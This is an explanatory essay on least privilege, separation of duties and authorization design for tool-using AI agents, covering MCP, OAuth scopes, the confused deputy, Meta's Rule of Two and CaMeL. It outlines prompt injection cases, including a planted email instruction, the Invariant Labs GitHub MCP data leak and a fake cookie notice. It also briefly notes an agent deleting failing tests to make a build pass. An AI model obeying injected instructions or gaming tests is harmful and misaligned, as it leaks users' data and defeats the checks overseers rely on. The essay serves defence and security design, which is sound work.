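# Least privilege and separation of duties for autonomous AI agents

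## The 1975 principles and the agents they are now applied to

Organisations use least privilege and separation of duties to limit what any one party can do. Least privilege means that each program and user should have only the permissions its job requires, so a program for printing reports cannot delete the records it prints. Separation of duties means that no single party should be able to complete a sensitive operation alone, which is why in many firms the clerk who enters a payment cannot also approve it. Computer scientists wrote down least privilege in the early 1970s for machines that many people shared, and separation of duties came into computing from accounting. Companies now apply both rules to AI agents that read mail, query databases and change code with little supervision. The rules fit these agents imperfectly because they were developed for programs with a known function and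 people with interests of their own.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only turns text into text. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by making tool calls over several steps. A tool call is a request by the model that makes outside software read, change or send something. After each call, the model reads the result and chooses the next call, so unlike in an ordinary script, no programmer sets the order of operations in advance. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells developers that they can connect a tool much as they would any other programming interface, except that the caller is a language model choosing a function based on the conversation.

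The path of a call is easiest to follow in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to tools and data. It involves a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that the user runs, such as a chat program or a code editor. It keeps the conversation and, under the division of roles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), enforces security policy and consent. A server offers tools, for instance access to a mailbox. A client is a connector inside the host that communicates with exactly one server. If a user wants a summary of unread mail, the call goes like this:

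1. The client fetches the server's list of tools, and the host puts their names and descriptions into the model's input beside the user's request.
2. The model outputs the name of a tool and its arguments, say a search for unread messages. Nothing outside the model has happened yet.
3. The host's code reads this output and applies whatever checks its developers built in. The client then sends the call to the server.
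4. The server checks the caller's authorization, queries the mailbox and returns the messages.
5. The host adds the messages to the conversation, and the model reads them before it chooses its next step.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, which is relevant to least privilege because the others are never shown to the model.

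The division of labour is similar outside MCP. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a flow in which the model outputs a call and the developer's application executes the code. Server tools are an exception. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that these tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's infrastructure, while client tools run in the developer's application. With a server tool, the search happens before any answer reaches the developer, so the developer's code cannot stop an individual call.

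### Who holds the credential

The terms "principal" and "permission", as used below, come from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which gave least privilege its usual wording. A principal is the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so the one accountable for their use. A permission is a particular form of allowed access, so reading a file and writing to it take different permissions. A credential, in the ordinary sense, is a secret such as a password, key or access token that a party presents to prove that it may act for a principal.

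Under the authorization rules in Model Context Protocol (2025), the client holds the credential for an MCP server on a network. An authorization server obtains the user's approval where necessary and issues an access token, which the client attaches to every request. The MCP server must confirm that the token was issued for it and may not pass the token through to other services, so it needs a separate credential for any further service it calls. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, compares the authorization server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer. Both servers act on behalf of the person who owns the mailbox or bank account being accessed. The model never needs access to the token.

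The arrangement has gaps. Authorization is optional in MCP. A server that runs on the user's own machine takes its credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts, and an agent with a tool for running shell commands in that environment may be able to print those credentials. Accountability is also limited. Since the July 2026 revision, announced in Model Context Protocol (2026), each request identifies the client, but only by an application's name and version, which don't show whose words led the model to make the call.

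Hiding the token from the model also gives limited protection, because anyone who can steer the model's tool calls can have the mailbox read without seeing the token. The model's effective authority, meaning everything it can cause to happen directly or through other components, is limited only by the token's permissions and the host's checks.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when an agent reads material containing text that the model then follows as an instruction. Suppose one of the unread messages ends with a line telling the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The host adds the whole message to the conversation, so the model receives that line in the same stream of text as the user's request. Developers train models to disregard such lines, which makes compliance less likely but does not prevent it the way memory protection prevents one program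 from writing into another's memory.

If the model complies, it outputs an ordinary call to the mail tool, the client attaches a valid token, and the server accepts the call as authorized. The attacker only has to send an email and does not need to steal a password.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most of the defence to the people who build hosts. Its rules on tools say that clients must treat a server's annotations about how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server, and that a human should always be able to deny a call. The protocol's general overview sounds stricter because it says hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But that "must" is in lower case, and the same page makes the word binding only in capitals. The overview also says that the protocol itself cannot enforce the rule. How much harm the email does then depends on what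 the token permits and on whether anyone else has to agree before the invoices are sent.

### The eight principles

Saltzer and Schroeder worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the Multics time-sharing system let many people use one computer at the same time. They were concerned with users who should not all have the same authority. In their airline example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his flights. The airline keeps that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. Controls this fine were rare in 1975, and many of the most widely used commercial batch systems could not keep a determined user away from anything stored on them.

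*Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) describes how Multics controlled access to files. Every running process carried an unforgeable identifier naming the person responsible for it, and the system checked that name against each file's list of permitted users. The design also let a user run someone else's unaudited program in one compartment and keep private files in another that the program could not reach, although this part was still unfinished in 1973. Such a borrowed program is probably the nearest thing in these papers to an agent, because it runs with the permissions of a person who did not write it and cannot vouch for what it will do.

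Saltzer's 1974 article had five design principles, and the joint paper a year later had eight. Saltzer and Schroeder presented them as lessons of experience, useful because nobody had a complete method for building a large general-purpose system without security flaws. Smith (2012), the author of a security textbook, went back over the list decades later. In a line each, the principles are:

1. Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple enough for people to inspect it.
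2. Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it.
3. Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
4. Open design: depend on secret keys, never on a secret design.
5. Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys instead of one.
6. Least privilege: give each program and user only the privileges the job needs.
7. Least common mechanism: let users share as little machinery as possible, since whatever they share can leak information or let one interfere with another.
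8. Psychological acceptability: match the controls to the way users think about protection, or they will set them wrongly.

Saltzer and Schroeder mentioned two further principles from physical security that they thought fitted computers less well. Work factor is the effort an attacker needs to defeat a safeguard. They doubted its relevance because attackers of the time often got in through software flaws, and nobody could measure the effort of finding one. Compromise recording means keeping a record of attacks even when the system fails to block them. They had doubts about this too, because an intruder who could change data might also change the record.

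Smith reports that later practice adopted both of these, the second as event logs. He found that simplicity, complete mediation and psychological acceptability, three of the original eight, fared worse. He considered complete mediation sensible but obsolete, because in a modern network the firewall, the spam filter and the antivirus product each make part of the decision and none has all the information. His objection may not apply to agents, because all calls to client tools pass through the host, so one program can check each of them.

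### Least privilege and the two keys

*The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, an informal memo (Saltzer, 1973), credits the idea of least privilege to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. The wording that became standard appears in the 1975 paper, which says that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduced the page containing this passage for a university security course.

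The same page gives three reasons for the rule. It limits the damage that an accident or error can do. It reduces the possible interactions between privileged programs to the minimum, which makes improper uses of a privilege less likely. And if someone suspects misuse of a privilege, fewer programs need to be audited. The 1975 version puts damage first, where the 1974 version had put interactions, and it extends the rule from "privileged" users to every user. Limiting damage seems the most important reason for agents too, since an instruction hidden in an email can cause harm only through actions the agent is able to take.

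An example from Saltzer's memo illustrates the argument about auditing. The traffic controller, a component of Multics, depended on a table of active processes. Any program in the innermost layer of the system that used pointer variables (variables holding the address of other data) had access to everything in that layer, including the table. Anyone certifying the traffic controller therefore had to inspect every one of those programs, even those that had little to do with it. Similarly, if only two of a firm's ten agents can send mail, the firm has to examine only those two after a leak by mail.

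In the same memo, Saltzer reported finding no serious conflict between least privilege and what the system was supposed to do. He thought most violations came from programmers' short-term convenience. He was judging the parts of an operating system, whose designers knew what each part was for. "The job" is harder to define for an agent that works out its steps as it goes.

Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to unlock a protection mechanism, which makes it more robust and flexible than one that needs a single key. Saltzer and Schroeder credited R. Needham with pointing out that this applies to computers. Once the mechanism is locked, different programs, organisations or individuals can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to gain access. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only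 if two people both give the correct command.

The 1975 list does not include separation of duties. The idea comes from accounting and commercial practice, where a firm assigns ordering goods, receiving them and paying for them to different employees so that none of them can invent a supplier and pay it. Clark and Wilson later formalized it for computer systems. Writers on security often treat it as the same idea as separation of privilege. According to Smith, in *Security Design Principles*, "separation of duty" has become the most common name, with "segregation of duty" and "separation of privilege" as variants. The distinction is still worth keeping, because requiring two keys sets two conditions on a single action, and both holders may be looking at the same request at the same moment. Divided duties are successive steps of a longer task, and each step can leave something for the next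 party to check.

In a hypothetical software project with a public repository, an outsider files an issue, which is a written bug report. An agent reads the issue and writes a fix. A reviewer then judges the fix, and a merger puts it into the protected branch, the copy of the code that the project releases.

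## What the least set of permissions is for an agent

Suppose the maintainer of that project asks an agent to summarise the repository's open issues. The agent reaches GitHub, which hosts the code, through an MCP server, and needs two read-only tools on one repository for this task. The maintainer has given it a classic personal access token with the "repo" scope, a named bundle of permissions. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), this token opens about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the maintainer can reach.

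In the worked example, the user can reach 50 repositories, 48 of them private. If every tool works on every repository, the agent has about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository but needs only two. A published attack, described in the next section, exploited the permissions the agent didn't need. A fine-grained token that allows only reading, and only in this repository, would remove most of them. But the maintainer may next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the token wouldn't allow that.

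### Sufficient and minimal grants

A set of permissions is least for a task if it suffices for the task and nothing can be removed from it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) defines this formally. A task T is a set of operations, such as listing issues and reading one. Each scope s authorises a set of operations M(s), which the vendor publishes. A grant F is a set of scopes, and its footprint A(F) is the union of M(s) for all scopes s in F, which is everything the holder may call. The grant is sufficient if T ⊆ A(F). It is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside A(F).

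Comparing footprints is a stricter test than dropping scopes one at a time. Google's advertising service AdSense has one scope for full access and another for reading. If an agent has only the full-access scope and its task is to read a report, dropping that scope would leave it with no access. The grant still isn't minimal, because the read-only scope does the same job with a smaller footprint. A grant is therefore minimal only if nothing in it can be removed or replaced with something narrower.

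The definition allows more than one least set of permissions for the same task. To read project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, an agent can use either of two scopes. The "bigquery" scope authorises 286 methods in 10 services, and 144 of those methods change something. The "cloud-platform.read-only" scope authorises 565 methods in 27 services, of which Xu counts 61 as changing something, despite the name. Both scopes are minimal because each is sufficient alone and neither authorises every method the other does.

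Xu measured how often a task has no unique minimal grant in the tables that Microsoft and Google publish. In Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's mail, files and directory services, this was true of about 30 per cent of tasks in each of the two main authorization modes. (A third mode gave 33.3 per cent, on only 24 tasks.) For Google the share was 3.2 per cent. Xu generated the tasks from the vendors' own groupings of operations and had no records of agents at work, so the rates for deployed agents could differ a good deal. Vendors could remove some of the ambiguity by adding a scope that covers only the operations two competing grants share, which would permit less than either grant. Xu attributes Google's lower rate to its finer scopes.

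The choice can matter a lot. Two minimal grants for editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel reach 6 and 265 operations.

### Putting a number on power

Set inclusion cannot rank the two BigQuery scopes, so software that has to pick one needs some numerical order of power. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or deciding who may do what. They attach the weights to a class of operation on a resource. Applied for illustration to single methods, and leaving administration aside, the weights give these totals:

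- bigquery: 142 × 1 + 144 × 3 = 574
- cloud-platform.read-only: 504 × 1 + 61 × 3 = 687

The narrower scope ranks first when a change has a weight of 3. If the weight is 5, the totals become 862 and 809 and the read-only scope ranks first. The order flips at about 4.4. Parkinson and colleagues concede that the absolute values of their costs are arbitrary but say that the ordering need not be. In a case like this, however, the values determine the ordering.

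Vendors' rating scales have the same problem. Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4. For the task of listing and creating certain consent records, one minimal permission reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) and another reaches 11, yet Microsoft rates both 4. In the two main modes, Xu found that the scale gave the same level to 67.4 and 74.4 per cent of such incomparable pairs, in which neither grant contains the other. It also tied about 61 per cent of the pairs in which one grant did contain the other, so much of the tying happens simply because the scale is coarse. Xu found a deeper problem when scoring grants on four measures: operations authorised, changes allowed, services reached and access to administrative functions. For 28.7 per cent of the incomparable Google pairs, two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders.

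A number is still necessary because somebody has to choose. But it reflects a preference for some kinds of risk over others, so Xu seems right to recommend showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

Models handle part of this choice well. Xu gave six frontier models lists that mixed minimal and larger grants and told them to take the one that added the least authority. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0 per cent of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1 per cent they took a grant when another option on the list was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. Agents do worse when they choose tools during a task. Parkinson and colleagues cite a benchmark of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30 per cent of the time. Xu's models had a complete list of options and an explicit instruction, which probably explains much of the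 difference.

### Permission and effective authority

A footprint counts the operations that a grant lets its holder call, but an agent can often cause more than that. For example, an agent on a company server may be allowed to edit files in a scripts folder but not to delete anything from the archive. Every night, a maintenance service with full rights runs one of those scripts. If the agent adds a line to that script that empties the archive, the service will delete the files on its next run, even though the agent stayed within its permissions.

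Karp (2026), in a mailing-list discussion, used a database to illustrate the distinction between permission and authority. A user may have permission only to invoke a service, but if the service updates a database in response, the user has the authority to make that update. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority at a given time as the set of operation–resource pairs that the agent can cause the deployment to perform, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. Timing matters in the script case because no file disappears until the service next runs. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) accounts for timing by giving formal definitions with both current and eventual bounds.

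The least set of permissions can therefore leave an agent with far too much authority. Taking away "delete" would not help here, because the agent never had it. The company has to take away write access to that one script, or have the service run a copy that the agent cannot change. Finding all such routes is hard. Parkinson and colleagues note that a component that issues credentials can measure only the authority it has issued, while the agent can do more through credentials left inside tools and through tokens kept by tool servers. A count of issued permissions is therefore best read as a lower bound on the agent's authority.

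### When the job is not known in advance

The definition takes the task T as given. That is reasonable for a phone app, because a developer builds it for a fixed purpose and chooses its permissions, and others can inspect its code to see whether it needs them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent has no such developer and no fixed program to inspect. Its task comes from a request in ordinary language, and that request can change.

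The least set of permissions was hard to specify in advance even before agents. A blog post, *The Myth of Least Privilege (or why we love equivalence classes)* (2006), gave the example of a word processor, which runs with access to every file the user might open because whoever writes the policy cannot know which ones the user will choose. Similarly, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that organisations settled for giving staff permissions by role because nobody could reassign a person's permissions for every task.

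Christodorescu and colleagues give a browser agent the instruction "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should lose permission to comment. Clearing the agent's context and working out its permissions again is secure but discards what it has learned. Keeping the context means working out the new permissions with untrusted text from the web page still in it.

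The least set of permissions is harder to define when an agent discovers more work during the task. While summarising issue 745, the agent may find that it depends on another issue and decide to summarise both. Most users would welcome that, but the request never mentioned the second issue, and text on a web page has changed what the agent does, as in a prompt injection. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the two cases by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and a list of permissions drawn up beforehand includes neither.

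*Empirical Evaluation* is more hopeful because an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute the permissions when it assigns the work. Doing this for human staff was impractical. The argument is persuasive for the GitLab comment, where the text names the operation and the object, but weaker where the text names only a result. Predicting permissions is also unreliable at present. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which frontier models withheld some access that tasks needed and granted some that they didn't need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to tie permissions to the current task and adjust them as it evolves.

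### Five places to cut

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, define least privilege for agents at five levels. Here they are for the agent that summarises issues:

| Level | What the control decides | In the issue summary |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | Which tools the model can see | Two of about 40 |
| Call | Whether the current step needs the chosen tool | Reading while it gathers issues, no calls while it writes the summary |
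| Arguments | Which object, recipient, path or amount a call may name | This repository only |
| Data returned | How much of the result reaches the model | Issue text without reporters' email addresses |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | One long discussion to condense, and no token |

The first level is the simplest to apply. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority and withholds high-risk ones until the task needs them. Surapani and colleagues warn that hiding tools is not enough, because each remaining tool keeps its full access. With the classic token, a single tool for reading issues works in all 48 private repositories.

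Only a limit on arguments fixes that, and common tokens express such limits poorly. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one application act on a user's account in another, ties a scope to a kind of operation, such as initiating a transfer. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) objects that the user's task implies a particular transfer with specific arguments. The server treats every transfer under that scope as equally authorised.

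At the data level, *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the agent in two. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile, and a short-lived one carries out a single task and then disappears. A filter between them passes on only the personal details that the task requires. The filter adapts its policy by rewriting prompts based on earlier results, so it can misjudge what a task needs. The design also adds a firewall with fixed rules for messages to and from outside services.

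Permission limits set at the first four levels can fail at the fifth. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent with permission to summarise invoices. The agent reads a message requesting a payment and passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit. The payment goes through because the sub-agent's credential is valid.

### How much permission goes unused

Microsoft's own study of cloud permissions found that the accounts of people and programs use only 1 per cent of the permissions they hold. Parkinson and colleagues trace the figure to a March 2023 post by Joy Chik on Microsoft's security blog, which also announced new features in the company's identity products. The figure is more than three years old, and Microsoft had a commercial interest in reporting it.

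A GitHub workflow is a file of automated steps, such as compiling and testing code, that GitHub runs when something happens in a repository. In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) analysed 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories and found that 99.8 per cent had read-write access instead of read-only access. This is a rough measure of excess permissions, since some workflows, such as those that publish a release, need write access.

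Practice has improved somewhat since. In *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Huang and Lin compared 18,938 workflows from active, fairly popular repositories as they stood in December 2022 and September 2024. The share that declared no permissions, and so ran with the default ones, fell from 84.7 to 74.9 per cent. The share that set permissions separately for each job, as the guidelines advise, rose from 6.3 to 9.5 per cent. These results don't give a newer value for the 99.8 per cent figure, because a workflow that declares no permissions may have a narrow default.

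An unused permission is not always unnecessary. An engineer may hold the right to restore a database for years before needing it, and that right would look excessive in a usage log. The Microsoft figure therefore probably overstates the surplus, though not by enough to change the overall conclusion. A person may hold an unused permission for years without causing harm, but an agent with the same permission can use it as soon as someone plants the right instruction in a file it reads.

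### "Fix the failing build"

A build is the automatic compiling and testing of a project, and it can fail for many reasons. A bug requires a change to one source file. An expired password may require access to the project's settings, and a brief network fault may require only running the build again. Until the agent has read the error log, T has no definite content, so there is no minimal grant to find. A grant that covers every possible cause exceeds what any one of them requires, but one that covers only the most likely cause will sometimes produce a false denial, the refusal of a legitimate action.

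An agent needs only read access to diagnose a fault, whatever the cause turns out to be. In an illustrative simulation by Parkinson and colleagues, the agent reads the code, requests write access once it knows the fault, and gives up that access after six minutes, when it has pushed the fix. The definition of least privilege works here if the owner applies it to each stage separately.

Whether a set of permissions is enough for an agent to fix a bug depends on what counts as a fix. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a practical way to test the rules that repositories give to coding agents: make a requested permission unavailable, run the task, and check whether the resulting program still passes its functional tests. If it does, the task did not need the permission. But if the only condition were a passing build, the agent could delete the failing test, so write access to the test folder would be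 enough and access to the source code would look unnecessary. *Aletheia* calls for tests that cover the intended task, which here means at least that the original tests must still run.

An agent's effective authority can also exceed the permissions it was granted. Suppose the workflow runs a build script from the branch that the agent may edit, and the workflow's own token can write to the whole repository. The agent can then use that token by editing the script. The owner can block the agent from editing build scripts, but then the agent can't fix one when a task requires it.

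## Permissions that are harmless alone and dangerous together

An agent can be unsafe even when it has only the permissions it needs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical assistant, Email-Bot, that summarises new mail, looks through older mail for context and sends replies. This job requires permission to read messages from strangers, read the rest of the mailbox and send mail. But a prompt injection in a spam message can make Email-Bot forward private mail to the spammer.

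### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this problem its name. It describes how Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The staff had given the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX so that it could record statistics there, but the billing file was in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write to SYSX.

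Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with the authority of both the user who started it and, through the licence, Tymshare. It should have written the debugging output under the user's authority, which did not cover the billing file, but it could not tell the operating system which authority it was using. Checking file names would not have fixed this, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and SYSX held other sensitive files.

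An agent that reads a public issue can go wrong in the same way:

1. An outsider may file issues in the public repository but may not read the private ones, just as Tymshare's user could run the compiler but not write to the billing file.
2. The maintainer gives the agent a token for both kinds of repository. The token corresponds to the compiler's licence.
3. The outsider files an issue that tells the agent to copy a private file into a public comment. This instruction corresponds to the file name.
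4. The model outputs one call to read the file and another to post the comment.
5. GitHub finds a valid token and carries out both calls.

The check at the last step tests the agent's authority, but it should test the outsider's. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which specific actions anyone has authorised.

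Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, which soon proved inadequate because some programs needed more than two. The compiler could make this choice because separate pieces of its code wrote the statistics and the debugging output. A model has no separate pieces for handling the maintainer's request and the outsider's issue. A token records who passed authority to whom, but not where the content behind a tool call came from. Surapani and colleagues, who treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, conclude that a decision about the call needs a record of both.

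Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. A user would give the compiler a capability for his output file instead of a name, and a user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one. This helps when an agent's task involves one public repository, since the maintainer can give it a capability for that repository alone. It helps less when the task requires both private files and public comments, because the agent then needs both capabilities and the outsider only has to get it to use them together.

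### The GitHub demonstration

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs carried out this kind of attack on repositories it had set up for the purpose. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an account with a public repository for a small game and several private ones, connected to Claude 4 Opus through GitHub's MCP server. The researchers planted instructions in a public issue. The user then asked the agent only to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read because the repository was public. The data included the user's salary and plans to move abroad. By default, the application asks the user to approve each call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow calls.

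This was a demonstration, and neither Invariant Labs nor heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* describes a theft from a real victim. The server's code had no bug, so GitHub could not have fixed the problem by patching the server.

The case was an ordinary failure of least privilege, though writers often cite it as evidence that combinations of permissions are dangerous. Parkinson and colleagues note that a read-only token for the one repository would have stopped the attack. A small change to the task makes it a better example of a dangerous combination. If the maintainer asks the agent to answer public issues using private design notes, the agent needs to read the issues, read the notes and post comments. No narrower token would allow it to do the task, and the same attack still works.

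Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, and it sells tools for enforcing such rules. The limit would stop the leak, but it would also prevent the agent from using the notes to answer issues.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave the dangerous combination its usual name. Willison, a software developer who also coined the term "prompt injection", was writing mainly for people who connect tools from different suppliers. Meta published its Agents Rule of Two on 31 October 2025 and acknowledged the trifecta as an inspiration. The two lists of properties are close but not identical:

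| Willison's lethal trifecta | Meta's Rule of Two |
|---|---|
| Exposure to untrusted content | A: processing untrustworthy inputs |
| Access to your private data | B: access to sensitive systems or private data |
| The ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal your data | C: changing state or communicating externally |

Willison's list covers data theft, while Meta's also covers damage. For example, an agent might read customers' complaints and be able to restart a company's servers, but be unable to send anything out. Because it lacks that third part of the trifecta, a hostile complaint cannot make it leak data. But it has all three of Meta's properties, so the complaint might make it shut down the service.

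Willison and Meta also give different advice. Willison tells users to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, because an attacker can keep rephrasing an instruction until one version gets through. He counts loading an image from a web address as external communication, along with providing a link that the user clicks, because both can carry data out. Meta's rule allows an agent at most two of the three properties within a session until research makes prompt injection reliably detectable. An agent that needs all three may run only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable form of validation.

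Meta shows three ways to bring Email-Bot within the rule. The owner can remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without private data. The owner can also limit C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. Checking drafts is the most practical option for a real mailbox, but how well it protects depends on how carefully the person reads them, and Meta mentions users who confirm warnings blindly. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, since an agent with only two properties can still make mistakes or hold permissions it doesn't need.

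Both rules limit what permissions allow in combination. In their review of authorization for agents, Surapani and colleagues list the lack of such limits among the main gaps in existing mechanisms.

### What the agent has already read

Checking only an agent's current permissions is not enough to enforce such a rule. Suppose the agent that answers issues reads the private notes at 10:00 and loses access to them at 10:05. At 10:10 it reads a hostile issue and posts a comment. It never held all three permissions at once, but the notes stayed in its context after it lost access and could end up in the comment.

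Parkinson and colleagues therefore make the properties "sticky". They write U for untrusted input, S for sensitive data and X for a channel that reaches outside or changes state. The set Π contains the properties of every permission the agent has held during the session, including those it has given up. The component that issues credentials refuses a request for a permission with properties p if {U, S, X} ⊆ Π ∪ p. In the example, Π is {S} after the agent reads the notes and {S, U} after it reads the issue, so it cannot then get permission to comment. Sub-agents inherit Π, and the agent cannot empty it by asking for a new session. Permissions also cost more as a session nears the forbidden combination.

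Meta's rule lets an agent start with untrusted web pages and external communication, then move to private data after a one-way switch turns communication off. The sticky rule forbids this, because Π would already contain U and X, so the agent could not get S. Meta's version seems adequate against theft, because a message sent before the agent read anything private cannot contain private data. It is weaker if the agent could change state before the switch, since an injected instruction might have made it plant a script that collects the data later.

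The sticky rule depends on the operator discarding the agent's context, memory and caches when the session ends, and it cannot track data that the agent has passed to an unrelated principal.

Financial firms had a rule of this kind long before AI agents. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) expressed mathematically the code of practice for market analysts, who may not advise a company if they have inside knowledge of a competitor. The model groups files into one dataset per company and puts the datasets of competing companies into the same conflict-of-interest class. An analyst may open a file only if it belongs to a dataset they have already used or to a class in which they have not opened any files.

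A new analyst may open any company's files first. After opening a file on Oil Company A, the analyst may still open Bank A's files but not Oil Company B's. If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, Oil Company A's files would be off limits instead. To apply the rule, the computer records who has opened which files in a table with a row for each person and a column for each file.

Brewer and Nash insisted that the rule apply to people, because otherwise an analyst could open both oil companies' files through two different programs. Sub-agents would create the same loophole if they did not inherit the session's history. Because analysts cannot forget on request, a firm needs at least five of them to serve five competing clients. It can serve the same clients with one agent by discarding the agent's context between clients.

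The model also restricts writing. An analyst who has read Oil Company A's files could copy them into Bank A's dataset, where a colleague working for Oil Company B might read them. Brewer and Nash therefore let a user write to a company's dataset only if that user could read no other company's unsanitised data. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, pointed out that under this rule a user can get write access to only one object, and only early in the system's life. Information-flow rules for agents have a similar problem.

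### CaMeL: labels on each value

Restricting an agent based on its session history is imprecise, because one message from a stranger limits everything the agent does afterward, including steps the message could not have influenced. Information-flow designs label individual values instead. A leading example is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025.

CaMeL uses two models, following a pattern Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, but never sees what the tools return. The quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with where it came from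 (its sources) and who may see it (its readers). Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm. The plan, simplified from an example by Nikolaou and colleagues, has three lines:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
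address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The request then runs like this:

1. The privileged model writes all three lines before anything reads the channel.
2. The interpreter fetches the messages and stores them with a label naming the channel as their source.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an email address. The address inherits the label of the messages it came from.
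4. The interpreter passes the proposed message, the address and their labels to the policy. If the policy allows the call, the interpreter sends the message.

A stranger might post an instruction in the channel to send private files elsewhere. Nothing would happen, because the plan has no line for that and the privileged model never sees the instruction. But if the stranger posted a false address for Bob, the plan would stay the same and the quarantined model might return the wrong address. Only the policy could then stop the message. One example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids direct messages to recipients whose addresses came from untrusted sources. It would block the false address, but also Bob's real one, because both came from the channel.

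A fixed plan protects the choice of actions better than it protects the data those actions use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this weakness in agents that operate a computer through its screen. The researchers hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Policies are hard to write for such agents because the same click might close a window or delete a file.

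### Security and lost usefulness

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel, with injections planted in the data that agents read. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran the banking tasks and found that CaMeL with its policies switched on blocked every attack in the runs that finished. They report that CaMeL's original evaluation had two successful injections. One was counted only because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the benchmark's text matching scored as a successful attack.

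Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. In the *SecureClaw* test, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking, against 59 for SecureClaw. In the banking reruns, it succeeded in 18 of 48 attempts with policies on, about half as many as with them off, but some injections succeeded with policies off. Both reruns come from researchers with competing designs, and *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, the loss in both is too large for differences in set-up alone to explain it convincingly.

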